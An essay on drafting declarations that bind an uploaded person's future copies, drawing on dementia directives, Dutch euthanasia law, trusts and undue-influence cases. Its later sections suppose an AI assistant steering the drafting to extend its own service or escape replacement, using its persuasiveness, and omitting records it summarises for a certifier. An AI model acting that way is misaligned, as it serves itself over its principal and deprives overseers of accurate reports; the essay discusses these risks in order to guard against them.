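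The experiment has limits that matter for Ada. The researchers left the earlier wish unwritten in the story so that legal obligation wouldn't influence the answers. The participants were a convenience sample who faced only one kind of decision, about life and death, and none of them considered a copy. If people will set aside a clear-headed choice in favour of a confused patient's, they would presumably do so at least as readily for an articulate upload, though they might judge differently when money is at stake. Ada's sister would be judging from the outside, where deference to the later self was strongest, so Ada can't count on bystanders to uphold the declaration she signed.

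*How to End Our Stories* (Toomey, 2021) draws on an online survey of 235 American seniors and interviews with 25 more. Toomey wanted to know which theory best matched their views on when the law should let others make decisions for someone with dementia. The first theory bases this on how well the person's brain works, the second on whether they still act on the values that define them, and the third on whether their decisions still follow from their life story. He found a near-consensus for the third. Participants wanted to lose their legal powers only when they were no longer the same person, which they understood as a break in their life story.

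Toomey acknowledges that his sample was small, and he interviewed only people in retirement communities in one Massachusetts town. An unedited upload would do well on the test, since waking up on a server, though strange, follows from the earlier part of the story, in which Ada arranged it. It would be harder to argue that the clinic's copy passes. Two forks continue the same story equally well, so the test does not distinguish between them.

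Toomey's survey asked seniors how a substitute should decide for someone with dementia. 63% wanted the decision the person would have made, 33% wanted an independent judgement of the person's best interests, and 4% would let substitutes consider their own interests. Since a third of these seniors would not insist on their own earlier views, Ada should hesitate to assume that everyone in her position would want to bind a later self.

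### Authenticity as the test

The participants' talk of a true self resembles a proposal of Carter's. Carter thinks that Dworkin's two arguments gave the same answer because both depend on which decision fits Margo's authentic self, and that Dworkin's only mistake was to take authenticity to mean a life that holds together as a whole. Carter replies that lives aren't unified in this way. At 18, Carter sang in a band and felt certain that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but later dropped the idea without losing anything authentic. A white supremacist who gives up his views after seeing the evidence hasn't betrayed himself in any way worth regretting.

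Carter adapts a different account, from the philosopher John Christman, in which a preference is authentic if the person wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Because Margo can't reflect, whoever decides for her must ask what she would conclude if she could think it over but were otherwise as she is now. Everything Firlik saw suggests that she would embrace her contentment and reject the directive. Carter treats a drinker's craving or a feverish patient's pleas differently because those states pass and the person may repudiate what they wanted, whereas Margo's dementia is permanent.

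But restoring Margo's power to reflect might also restore her horror of dementia. Carter grants that this is conceivable but sets it aside because there is no evidence that the present Margo has any such worry. That seems hasty, since the disease may have removed the thoughts that would count as evidence. Choi, in the paper by Cantor and colleagues, would avoid the problem by denying that authentic preferences have to be reflective. Many healthy people make large decisions on instinct, and nobody denies that they direct their own lives.

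An ordinary upload can reflect for itself. If it thinks about Ada's spending limit for a month and still finds it foolish, its preference is authentic on both Carter's and Choi's accounts. The copy from the clinic is a harder case. It may reflect for a year and still be delighted to have lost its fear. Christman requires that such reflection be free of manipulation, so the answer depends on how the edit came about. If the host secretly removed the fear to sell more trading services, the copy's delight doesn't show that its preference is authentic. If the copy asked for the change after long thought, it resembles a patient after therapy, and Carter defends therapies that help people build a new sense of themselves.

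Edits also differ from dementia in that they may be reversible. Carter ignores what a healthy Margo would think because the healthy Margo is never coming back. But a clinic might restore the copy's dread of poverty in an afternoon. The restored version might be appalled at the investment in the start-up, and the fearless version would be just as appalled at the restored one's hoarding. Each passes the authenticity test by its own standards. Authenticity can help show whether a copy's wish deserves respect, but it can't be used to determine which of two sincere copies directs the trustee.

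Carter's advice on drafting is of more use to Ada. If Margo had refused resuscitation and her only stated reason was to avoid living with dementia, her present happiness would remove that reason, and a doctor could set the refusal aside. If she had also written that resuscitation is violent and seldom works on frail people, that reason would still hold, and the doctor should respect the refusal. Ada might similarly forbid the holder of her office to put more than a twentieth of the savings into any one company. If her only stated reason is that she has always dreaded being poor, an upload that has grown calmer over the years can fairly reply that the reason no longer applies. If she adds that her sister lives on the income, that reason holds for as long as her sister is alive, whoever holds the office and however little they fear being poor.

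## Deciding who may revoke or override it

A person who gives an order can normally withdraw it, and an upload of Ada that finds her spending limit foolish will want to withdraw it. Whether it can depends on who counts as the principal. If every copy does, any of them can revoke the declaration, so it lasts only until one objects. If no copy does and the biological Ada has died, there may be nobody who can revoke it, even when the copies, the trustee and Ada's sister all agree it is doing harm.

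If any one copy can revoke the declaration, revocation becomes more likely as copies multiply. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of wanting to revoke in a given year. With ten copies deciding independently, the chance that at least one wants to is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. New copies think so much alike that the real figure would start nearer 5% and rise as their lives diverged.

Ada can avoid both extremes by separating the power to act under the declaration from the power to change it. In English companies, for example, the directors run the business, but normally only the shareholders can change the company's constitution, by a three-quarters vote. The holder of Ada's office could likewise direct her investments for decades without being able to alter the terms of the office. But this works only if courts respect the separation, and how far they let people bind themselves against a later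 change of mind depends largely on what the decision is about.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* recounts how five Dutch bodies had to rule on a real directive, unlike the imaginary one Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about. Under Dutch law, a doctor who ends a patient's life commits no crime if the patient asked voluntarily and after careful thought, her suffering is unbearable and hopeless, and the doctor meets several other conditions. Once a patient can no longer express her will, an earlier written request can replace a spoken one.

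The patient was 74 and had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had developed dementia fairly young and spent years in a nursing home, and the patient was determined to avoid that. Soon after her diagnosis, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right for such", in a clause that ended "at my request". Over the next year she told her general practitioner that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home, but she never asked for it to be carried out. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now". She probably lost the ability to decide at some point that year.

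When she entered a nursing home in The Hague, her husband asked the geriatrician there to act on the directive. The geriatrician asked the patient several times whether she wanted to die, and she replied that things hadn't got that bad yet. In April 2016, after consulting two independent doctors, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the patient's coffee, which the husband and daughter knew about. The patient drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip, and as the lethal drug went in she woke and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician quickly gave the rest.

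The committee that reviews such deaths found against the doctor. It thought the two versions of the clause contradicted each other and that she should have stopped when the patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. She had told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case since the law took effect in 2002, with murder as an alternative charge, though they asked the court not to punish her. The Hague District Court acquitted her, reasoning that if the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would have been pointless.

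In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the acquittal. According to its English summary (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2020), a doctor may look beyond the wording of a directive to other circumstances that show what the patient intended, but the directive must still ask specifically for euthanasia in a state where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will. Her later words or behaviour can rule euthanasia out if they show that her actual condition isn't the one she described. A doctor who expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour may also have reason to give medication beforehand. The court also set aside the disciplinary warning, although according to its news release, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), an appeal of this kind has no legal consequences for the people involved.

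In *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, Asscher and van de Vathorst distinguish revoking a euthanasia directive from giving evidence about whether it applies. A competent patient can revoke her directive by saying so or by making it clear in some other way. Once she has lost capacity she can't revoke it, but what she says still counts as evidence about whether it applies, and the doctor must not go ahead if she behaves as though she wants to live. Ada could treat the clinic's copy similarly. It shouldn't be able to revoke anything, but if it reports that the host has tampered with the upload's logs, the certifier ought to listen.

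Buijsen objects that the court based its ruling only on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioned the human rights treaties that protect life and private life. He adds that the law's phrase about patients who can't express their will, read literally, fits only someone in a deep coma. Hughes (2020), in *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution*, is more worried about evidence from outside the document, because doctors may misremember conversations and relatives may have conflicts of interest. If a conversation made the patient's wishes clearer, the clarification could have been written down.

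Hughes's point applies more strongly to Ada, because her AI will have decades of conversations to use in reconstructing what she meant. The Dutch patient's wording was hard to apply because "I" could refer to the woman who signed or to the woman in the nursing home. If Ada writes "at my request", every copy can claim that "my" refers to it. She should name the biological Ada, or the holder of her office, each time.

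Cases like this one remain rare. Buijsen counts 947 deaths by euthanasia involving dementia between 2012 and 2019, of which 14 were based on a written directive. According to RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch review committees, doctors reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia in 2025, including 499 for dementia. The patient was still competent in 492 of those 499 cases. That year the committees judged 11 cases based on an earlier written request, including four carried over from 2024.

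By then, doctors had looser guidance. *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that after the ruling, the committees advised that a doctor need not agree the time or manner of death with a patient who can't understand the subject. Even so, most doctors told people with dementia to act at "five to 12", while they could still decide. Ada could likewise transfer her property while she can still decide, since nobody will have to interpret a transfer she completes herself.

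Quebec has allowed advance requests for assisted death since October 2024. More than 2,100 have been approved, according to The Gentle Light's news summary, *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions*. That figure measures demand, and gives little indication of how many people will die under their requests or what will happen if they resist. One woman's conditions include her ability to remember her children, according to Lethbridge News Now. Canada's federal law still treats advance consent as an offence. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Survey shows support for MAID advance consent, but ethical concerns persist* reports that participants in a federal consultation on changing this wanted people to have regular opportunities to review, amend or cancel their requests. Ada could re-sign her declaration every five years. That would partly answer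 Dresser's complaint about ignorance, because by 75 she might have met an upload.

### Cancelling a directive by conduct

English law gives more weight to what people do after signing. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse medical treatment in advance and can withdraw the refusal, without putting the withdrawal in writing, while she still has capacity. The refusal also fails if she has done anything clearly inconsistent with it remaining her fixed decision.

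A case from two years before the Act, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, shows the sort of conduct that counts. A young woman had signed a directive refusing blood transfusions because she was a Jehovah's Witness. She later became engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to the Muslim faith of her childhood, and stopped going to Witness meetings. When she fell gravely ill and couldn't speak for herself, her father asked the court to let the doctors give her blood, and Mr Justice Munby agreed. He held that anyone who relies on such a directive must prove it is still valid, and that a clause making it irrevocable, or requiring her to revoke it in writing, would be void.

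So Ada can't make a refusal of treatment irrevocable in England, however firmly she words it. Her directive about her body should also specify that only the biological Ada's words and actions count as hers. Otherwise, the upload could cancel her refusal of a blood transfusion by joining a different church.

The rule would not work for her property, because three copies with separate lives will constantly do things inconsistent with what she signed. The trustee should not act differently if the upload gives money to a stranger or the second instance lectures on thrift.

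### Binding oneself for the length of an illness

Some legal systems hold psychiatric patients to a directive over their later objections. Someone whose illness comes and goes can use a *self-binding directive* to instruct clinicians to treat her during an episode even if she then refuses. The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care lets people aged 16 or over write one while they can weigh their own interests. They describe the circumstances in which it should apply, the treatment they want and how long the treatment may last. A judge must still authorise the compulsory treatment.

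In the United States, the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023 is a model law that takes effect only in states that adopt it. It lets a person make a mental health directive that she can't revoke during a psychiatric event she has described in it. She can revoke it at any other time. Decades earlier, Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, discussed an earlier proposal under which patients would authorise a psychiatrist to commit them, and warned that it conflicted with constitutional rights, including the right to travel.

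The best evidence on whether patients want self-binding directives comes from Britain. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 565 answered an open question about the directives. The researchers classed 463 of the answers (82%) as supportive, 37 (7%) as ambivalent and 65 (12%) as opposed. Among the supporters, 411 (89%) said their main reason was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Opponents raised practical problems and human rights, and some said their thinking when ill was valid.

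The respondents chose to take part, and about two in five left the question blank, so the figure for all people with the condition is probably not 82%. Their reasons matter more for Ada than the percentage does. Most supporters had already been through the state they wanted protection from, and they disowned it once they were well. Ada, however, has never been an upload, and an upload's calm about money is not an episode that it will recover from and regret.

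She could use a self-binding clause for a malfunction, though. Suppose the upload's memory begins to fail and it insists that nothing is wrong. The clause could let the trust protector suspend the upload's authority until someone repairs it, then require the protector to restore that authority. The clause should leave the upload running. Switching off an upload that objects would be closer to the psychiatric commitment that worried Schelling, and it would happen without a judge's approval.

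### What an owner can make permanent

A competent person can revoke her will at any time before she dies, even if it includes the words "this is final", and she can cancel a power of attorney just as freely. In both cases she still owns everything, so nobody else loses property when she changes her mind.

Unlike a patient in England, a property owner can bind her later selves by using a trust. In most American states, the settlor can revoke a trust unless the document makes it irrevocable. If Ada makes hers irrevocable and transfers her shares to it, the transfer binds her later selves as a completed gift would.

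That is a large sacrifice for a woman of 58, who may need the money herself for another thirty years. The usual compromise is a trust that she can revoke while she is alive and able to decide, and that becomes irrevocable when she dies. But if a judge ever accepted that the upload is Ada, the upload could argue that the settlor hasn't died and can still revoke the trust. She should therefore give the power to revoke to "the woman born on 4 March 1968", and state that it ends with the death of that woman's body and that no copy can exercise it.

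Many states let a settlor and all the beneficiaries together end even an irrevocable trust. An upload with the legal status of the settlor might persuade her sister to agree to do so. Naming a charity as another beneficiary would make unanimous agreement harder to get.

*Freedom of Testation / Freedom of Contract* (Hirsch, 2011) gives a practical reason for the law to enforce a dead woman's terms. It treats wills and contracts as two ways of transferring property that lawyers have separated too sharply. Hirsch leaves it to philosophers to decide whether people's autonomy in a will deserves respect after they die. He argues that people enjoy the prospect of what their heirs will receive, so the right to make a will encourages them to work and save. Ada gets that enjoyment at 58, whatever her copies turn out to be like, and she would get less of it if she knew that any copy could undo her plans.

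Hirsch also observes that an apparent gift is often part of an exchange. Ada's sister may have moved to the same town to look after her, expecting the income in return. They could turn this understanding into a contract in which Ada promises to leave the income in place, much as some people contract to make a particular will. The sister would then have her own claim if somebody tried to stop the payments. She would need the contract and a solvent estate or trust bound by it, but she wouldn't have to establish which copy was Ada.

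### Why courts hesitate to enforce self-command

Schelling, an economist, was puzzled that the law readily enforces promises to other people but gives little help to someone who wants to bind herself. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't authorise the managers to keep her there when she asks to leave. She can agree to pay them only if they succeed, but she can't sue them for letting her go. Joining the army does bind a person, because the army has its own interest in keeping her. A promise also needs someone else to receive it, because Ada can release herself from a promise to herself whenever she likes.

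Whether Ada and her upload can make a binding contract depends partly on whether they are the same person. If the upload is Ada, a promise between them is a promise to herself and has no legal force. If it is somebody else, the two could make a binding contract, provided software can legally make contracts. Ada can't rely on a promise between them being binding, which is a good reason to make her commitments to the trustee and her sister instead.

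Schelling took the case for more legal help seriously, but he saw several dangers. The wrong self may act first and bind the better one. Circumstances may also change. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is dying and has little reason left to abstain. Schelling thought the strongest objection was that once people can bind themselves, others can press them to do it. He cited a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation if she agreed to sterilisation. Similarly, a hosting company could refuse to store Ada's scan unless she irrevocably promised to keep every copy on its servers.

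Schelling thought the dangers were smallest where private arrangements, rather than the government, handled enforcement. Ada's AI could be such an arrangement, since it needs no court order to refuse to sell her shares. But Schelling also wanted an inspection. If someone who has had herself locked up screams to be let out, somebody must find out why before deciding that the contract is working as intended. An AI that refuses every request to revoke would skip this step, which is the strongest reason for Ada to give an outside person some power to override the document.

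Schelling accepted that two conflicting selves can both be authentic, which leaves the problem of dealing fairly with both. He thought bargaining between them was difficult because, like the evening smoker and the morning non-smoker, they are never present at the same time. Ada's copies are, so they can each hire a lawyer, trade one clause for another and write down what they agreed.

### Five revocation clauses and one dispute

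Suppose the biological Ada has died and her upload holds the office. The declaration forbids the holder to put more than 5% of the savings into any one company, and Ada wrote beside the limit that her sister lives on the income. The company that runs the upload's servers is short of money and needs a buyer within six months. The upload wants to revoke the limit and buy a large share of the company. The clinic's copy, which likes taking financial risks, agrees. The second instance and Ada's sister both think the company is badly run.

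The table shows who wins under five possible clauses. The last column changes one fact, so that the biological Ada is alive, able to decide and opposed to the purchase.

| Who may revoke a term | Result after Ada's death | Result if the biological Ada is alive and opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Any copy** | The upload wins at once | The upload still wins |
| **Only the biological Ada** | The sister wins, because nobody can revoke | The sister wins, because Ada refuses |
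| **A majority of all versions** | The upload wins, two to one | Two against two, so the limit stays and the sister wins |
| **Any copy, if the protector consents** | The sister probably wins, unless the upload first secures her income | The sister probably wins |
| **Any copy, after 90 days' notice** | The upload wins on day 90 | The upload wins on day 90 |

Letting any copy revoke the declaration is somewhat fair, because if all of them continue Ada equally, they have an equal right to change her mind. In practice, the copy quickest to revoke would decide for the rest. A copy could also threaten to revoke the whole declaration unless the others paid it, and the threat would be convincing if that copy had nothing to lose. The result in the last column is worse, because the living Ada could lose control of her own document to software started last week.

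Letting only the biological Ada revoke or override the declaration works well while she is able to. After her death, nobody can change the terms, even those that no longer make sense. If her sister dies, the limit will still protect an income that nobody receives. The upload will be unable to remove the limit, although it may be the only person the limit still affects.

A majority vote is hard to use as a compromise because the result depends on who may vote. If only qualifying copies can vote, the clinic's copy drops out, the upload and the second instance tie, and the sister wins. If every running copy can vote, the company that wants the money can start five more uploads beforehand. Even an honest majority of new forks is weak evidence of good judgement, since ten forks may agree only because they share a mistake Ada made before the scan.

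Of these requirements, only the protector's consent makes somebody consider the reasons. A good protector would notice that the sister's income is at stake and might approve the purchase if the upload first set aside enough money to pay her for life. A bad one might refuse everything to avoid being sued, or approve whatever the hosting company's lawyers proposed.

Waiting periods are the usual legal defence against haste. Schelling observed that they stop an impulsive self who is in charge long enough to sign a document but not to outlast the delay. The upload isn't impulsive, so it will wait out the delay. If the company had needed the money within sixty days, the sister would have won without anyone weighing her case.

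Delays are also less reliable for software because it can be paused or sped up. A host could pause the upload for 90 days, and to the upload, permission to revoke would seem to arrive a moment after it applied. A copy running at a hundred times normal speed would experience almost 25 years in the same period. Ada should count both calendar days and days the copy has spent running.

### A clause for Ada

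None of the five works alone for the whole of the declaration's life. Ada could combine them:

> 1. While I, the woman born on 4 March 1968, am alive and able to decide, only I can revoke or change this declaration. Nothing a copy says or does counts as my revoking or changing it.
> 2. Once I am dead or unable to decide, nobody can revoke it as a whole.
> 3. The holder of my office can then change a term that affects only itself. It must give the protector 90 days' notice, be running for at least 60 of those days, and confirm the change at the end.
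> 4. Any other change needs the same notice and confirmation and the protector's written consent. The holder must also notify every qualifying copy and everyone I have provided for. The protector must consider the reasons I gave for the term and hear any objections. A change that puts a person's income at risk needs that person's consent too.
> 5. In an emergency the protector can suspend a term for up to 30 days, but not twice in the same year.
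> 6. Changing clauses 1 to 6 always counts as a change under clause 4.

Clause 3 applies when an upload has outlived Ada and wants to change an order that affects only itself. The protector is notified so that someone can check that nobody else is affected. Running more slowly would probably qualify, but spending more on servers wouldn't if the money came from a fund the second instance also depends on.

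Under clause 4, the upload can't buy the company without the sister's agreement, but it can offer her something in return, such as an insurer's annuity that doesn't depend on the shares. She might refuse because she dislikes the upload, or demand far more than the risk justifies, and the protector couldn't overrule her. Ada may prefer that to letting the upload outvote her sister. After the sister dies, her consent is no longer needed, and the protector can agree to drop the limit because the reason for it is gone.

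Without clause 6, the upload could leave the spending limit alone and change the rule about who must consent to lifting it. It might claim that this change affected only its own powers and use the easier procedure in clause 3. Company constitutions have the same problem, and lawyers solve it the same way, by protecting the amendment rule at least as strongly as anything it protects.

Ada should also tell her AI to keep applying the old terms until the protector confirms the new ones through a channel that no copy controls. If the upload writes that it has revoked the limit, the AI should acknowledge the letter, forward it to the protector and buy nothing. The protector may still have agreed under pressure or because of a misleading file, and a waiting period won't reveal that.

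## Protecting the signing, certifying and amending from undue influence

A protector who agrees to lift Ada's spending limit may have read only the papers her AI chose to send. Courts have long dealt with a similar danger in wills. *Undue influence* is pressure that makes a document reflect someone else's wishes instead of the signer's, and a court can set the document aside if it finds such pressure. The pressure is usually applied in private, and the signer is dead by the time anyone challenges the will, so judges have to infer it from the circumstances.

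### How courts detect it

Frances Malnar was a 74-year-old widow in Wisconsin with advanced liver disease. Her 1971 will left most of her property to her nieces and nephews. Genevieve Malnar, who had married into the family, took her to the bank and the doctor, helped with her medicine, and paid her bills under a power of attorney. In July 1973 Genevieve called in a lawyer who had worked for Genevieve's mother and had never met Frances. Frances spoke mostly Croatian, so Genevieve translated. Through her, the lawyer heard that Frances wanted to leave Genevieve everything and that she had no sister, though she did have one. Frances at first refused to make a will, then seemed to agree. The lawyer came back the same day with a will and summarised it while Genevieve translated. Frances was too weak to use the pen properly and marked an X. She died five weeks later.

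The trial judge refused to accept the will, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his decision on two grounds (*In Re Estate of Malnar*, 1976). One was that nobody had shown that Frances understood the document. Genevieve had translated, but a state statute barred her from testifying about what she had told Frances.

The other ground was undue influence. A challenger in Wisconsin can prove it directly by showing that the signer was susceptible and that someone had the opportunity to influence the signer, was disposed to do so, and got the result they wanted. The challenger must prove each of these by clear and convincing evidence. Alternatively, if the main beneficiary had a confidential relationship with the signer and the circumstances were suspicious, the court presumes undue influence, and the beneficiary must show that its absence is more likely than not. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin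 explained that a confidant can easily dictate what goes into a will, either by drafting it or by finding the person who does. Genevieve's evidence that Frances was strong-willed and thought of her as a daughter wasn't enough to overturn the trial judge's finding, although the higher court accepted that it could have supported the opposite finding.

Ada's AI also pays the bills and could easily find her a lawyer. It might explain the lawyer's draft to her, and her wishes to the lawyer, without either of them checking what it left out.

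Jurisdictions differ on what raises a presumption of undue influence. Missouri requires a confidential relationship, a substantial benefit to the confidant, and some activity by the confidant that procured the will. Pennsylvania requires the first two and a signer of weakened intellect, so a challenge would be difficult if Ada signs at 58 in good health. English law has no such presumption for wills. According to vLex's *Undue Influence*, a challenger must prove coercion that overpowered the signer's own wishes. English law does allow the presumption for lifetime transfers, so it might help someone challenge the transfer of Ada's shares to her trust, but not her will.

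### Gifts to the person who drafts the document

Lawyers have their own rules because they are in a strong position to influence clients. In Illinois, according to ISBA's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, a lawyer may not ask a client for a substantial gift, or draft a document giving one to the lawyer or the lawyer's relatives, unless the recipient is related to the client. The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, a commentary on its model rules, advises that a client who wants to make such a gift should get detached advice from another lawyer.

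Under the California Legislature's *Probate Code section 21380*, courts presume that a gift to a dependent adult's carer is the product of fraud or undue influence if the adult signed the document while receiving care, or within 90 days before or after. The carer can rebut this with clear and convincing evidence, but pays the costs of the case if they fail. The presumption cannot be rebutted for a gift to the person who drafted the document.

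There is one exception for both. Under California's *Probate Code section 21384*, an independent lawyer can meet the giver without any beneficiary present, explain the consequences of the gift, try to find out whether anyone has pressured them, and sign a certificate that the gift is not the product of fraud or undue influence. The lawyer who drafted the document can sign the certificate only for a gift to a carer.

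A drafter may also have a conflict of interest without receiving anything. LexPlug's *Haynes v. First Nat'l State Bk. of NJ* summarises a 1981 New Jersey case in which the drafter represented both an elderly client and her principal beneficiary. The court held that this conflict raised the standard of proof for rebutting the presumption of undue influence to clear and convincing evidence. An AI that drafts Ada's declaration would have a similar conflict, because it works for her today and would be drafting the terms that determine which copy it works for later.

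### What counts as a benefit to an AI

Two of the usual elements of undue influence fit Ada's AI fairly easily. *In re Estate of Haneberg*, a Kansas case, describes a fiduciary relationship as one of blood, business, friendship or association in which one party places special trust in the other. Ada trusts her AI with all her money. The AI would also take part in the drafting if she let it write the text. But it inherits nothing, and courts have disagreed about whether anything less than an inheritance counts as a benefit.

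In *In re Estate of Stout* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2000), a man went with his sister-in-law to a lawyer's office to discuss her new will, which named him executor and left most of her estate to his son and granddaughter. The court held that serving as executor and collecting the fees was not a substantial benefit, and it refused to count the gifts to his family because they were her blood relatives. It distinguished cases in which a confidant had gained wide control, such as *In re Estate of LeVin*, where the executor's power to give the remainder of a $1.5 million estate to anyone he chose did count as a benefit.

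In *Burke v. Kehr* (1994), the Missouri Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion. A lawyer had drafted a client's will that left him most of the estate to distribute among charities he selected. The court held that he had received no substantial benefit, because any fees would be payment for work and other possible gains were speculative.

The Pennsylvania approach suits an AI better. Suppose a draft of Ada's declaration lets the AI invest as it thinks best whenever nobody holds her office. The AI then has a reason to prefer a vacancy, because the harder it is for a copy to qualify, the longer the AI runs the portfolio. Ada's actual instruction, to pay the bills and sell nothing, gives it much less reason to do so.

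An AI trained to earn approval would also benefit from a clause that favours an easily pleased copy, whether or not it enjoys the approval. The developer gains as well, because it collects subscription fees for as long as the office uses its product. Under *Stout* and *Burke*, a court would probably treat those fees as ordinary pay. Since software isn't a legal person, a judge would probably look for a human or company behind the influence, and might find nobody who intended it.

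Ada therefore needs her own definition of benefit. She could treat a term as benefiting the AI if it extends the AI's service, widens its discretion, makes it harder to inspect or replace, or favours a principal more likely to approve of the AI. Before accepting a term, her solicitor should ask whether she would still want it if a rival company's AI took over the next day.

She needn't strike out every term that fails this test, because keeping an AI that knows her affairs may be good for her too. Similarly, the American Bar Association says that lawyers may seek to be named as a client's executor, but that if their interest in the job could distort their advice, they should tell the client what they would earn and who else could do the work.

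### How persuasive an AI can be

The best evidence comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

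Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and could win £1,000. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

To find out why, the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, to match the coached debaters. Its lead over them disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

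The effect extended to money in the fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They also found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversations. This is reassuring about opinions, but a declaration Ada signs on the afternoon of the conversation will still be in force when she has forgotten why she agreed to it.

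These participants were talking to an unfamiliar AI about policies that mostly didn't affect their savings, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. Ada's AI has managed her affairs for years, and perhaps nobody has told it to persuade her of anything. Familiarity could make her trust it too much, or it could teach her when to ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and nobody has run an experiment that lasted for decades.

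Help with writing may influence Ada less visibly. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote essays with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. Topics in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted. So Ada could type every word of her declaration herself and still take its topics from the AI.

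None of this proves undue influence in the legal sense. Someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims has been persuaded, which the law generally allows, and an English judge would find no coercion. Ada has reason to guard against more than the courts do, because her AI could change her choices a great deal without overpowering her will.

### When Ada signs

Ada should write down by hand what she wants and why before she asks the AI anything about the declaration. In a case published by New Jersey Courts, a woman had drafted a client's will that benefited her own husband. She had to disprove undue influence, and she succeeded. The formal will made essentially the same gifts as a handwritten one. A handwritten note would likewise give Ada's solicitor something to compare with the final text. But it can't show what she would have wanted if she had never used the AI, which by then may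 have been describing her finances to her for twenty years.

She also needs independent advice from a solicitor the AI didn't find, in a meeting the AI doesn't attend or summarise. This costs money, and the solicitor will know far less about her affairs than the AI. The more likely failure is that he just writes down what she tells him.

In *Moses' Will, In re* (1969), the Mississippi Supreme Court considered the will of Fannie Moses, who was seriously ill and an alcoholic. She left almost all of her $125,000 estate to Clarence Holland, her lawyer and lover, who was 15 years younger. A respected lawyer with no connection to Holland had drafted the will. But according to LexPlug's *In re Will of Moses*, the majority held that she had received no real advice, because the drafting lawyer hadn't asked about her relationship with Holland or why she was leaving out her family. A dissenting judge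 replied that she was a competent businesswoman who had sought out an experienced lawyer and knew what she wanted. His objection points to a risk in every safeguard here, that a court or an official may override a choice that was really the person's own.

Greenleaf Trust's *Proving Undue Influence* (2025) describes a more recent case in which the drafting lawyer testified that her client had signed freely. Her testimony wasn't enough either, because the lawyer apparently hadn't probed deeply. Ada's solicitor should therefore ask her to explain each important term without notes and say what would change her mind about it. He should record her answers in her own words.

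Ordinary witnesses add little protection. They can confirm that Ada signed and seemed well, but they see only the last ten minutes of a process that may have taken months. The lawyer and his office manager both witnessed Frances Malnar sign with an X. An old friend who inherits nothing would be a more useful witness if Ada first spent an hour alone with her explaining the document. The friend might notice that Ada had started to talk like her AI, though she could also miss it, particularly if she used the same AI.

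A waiting period is more promising, because most of the measured effect of a single conversation disappears within months. Ada could sign now and confirm the declaration ten months later, without discussing it with the AI in between. If she is alive and able to decide but doesn't confirm it, no copy gets any authority. The cost is ten months of uncertainty. The wait will also achieve nothing if the AI raises the subject every week, so she might instruct it as follows:

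> Do not bring up my declaration with me. If I ask about it, answer in fifty words or fewer, tell me whether the term I ask about benefits you or your developer, and refer me to my solicitor. If part of it goes out of date, tell him, not me.

The word limit comes from the experiment with the coached debaters. It would probably make the AI about as persuasive as an expert human, which is still persuasive, and a short answer may leave out a warning she needs. The solicitor will see only what reaches him, so he should occasionally inspect the full record of her conversations with the AI.

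### When someone certifies a copy

The certifier faces the same danger as Frances Malnar's lawyer, who could learn only what his interpreter told him. A certifier who has to examine forty years of Ada's letters and the upload's running logs will be tempted to ask her AI for a summary. By then the AI may have worked with one of the candidates for months, and it could help that candidate just by leaving something out.

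The certifier should therefore obtain records directly from the custodian and keep a complete set. Checking a random sample can reveal widespread omissions. Suppose the AI passes on 10,000 records but has removed 3% of the originals from the file. If the certifier picks 100 originals at random and looks for each in the AI's file, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

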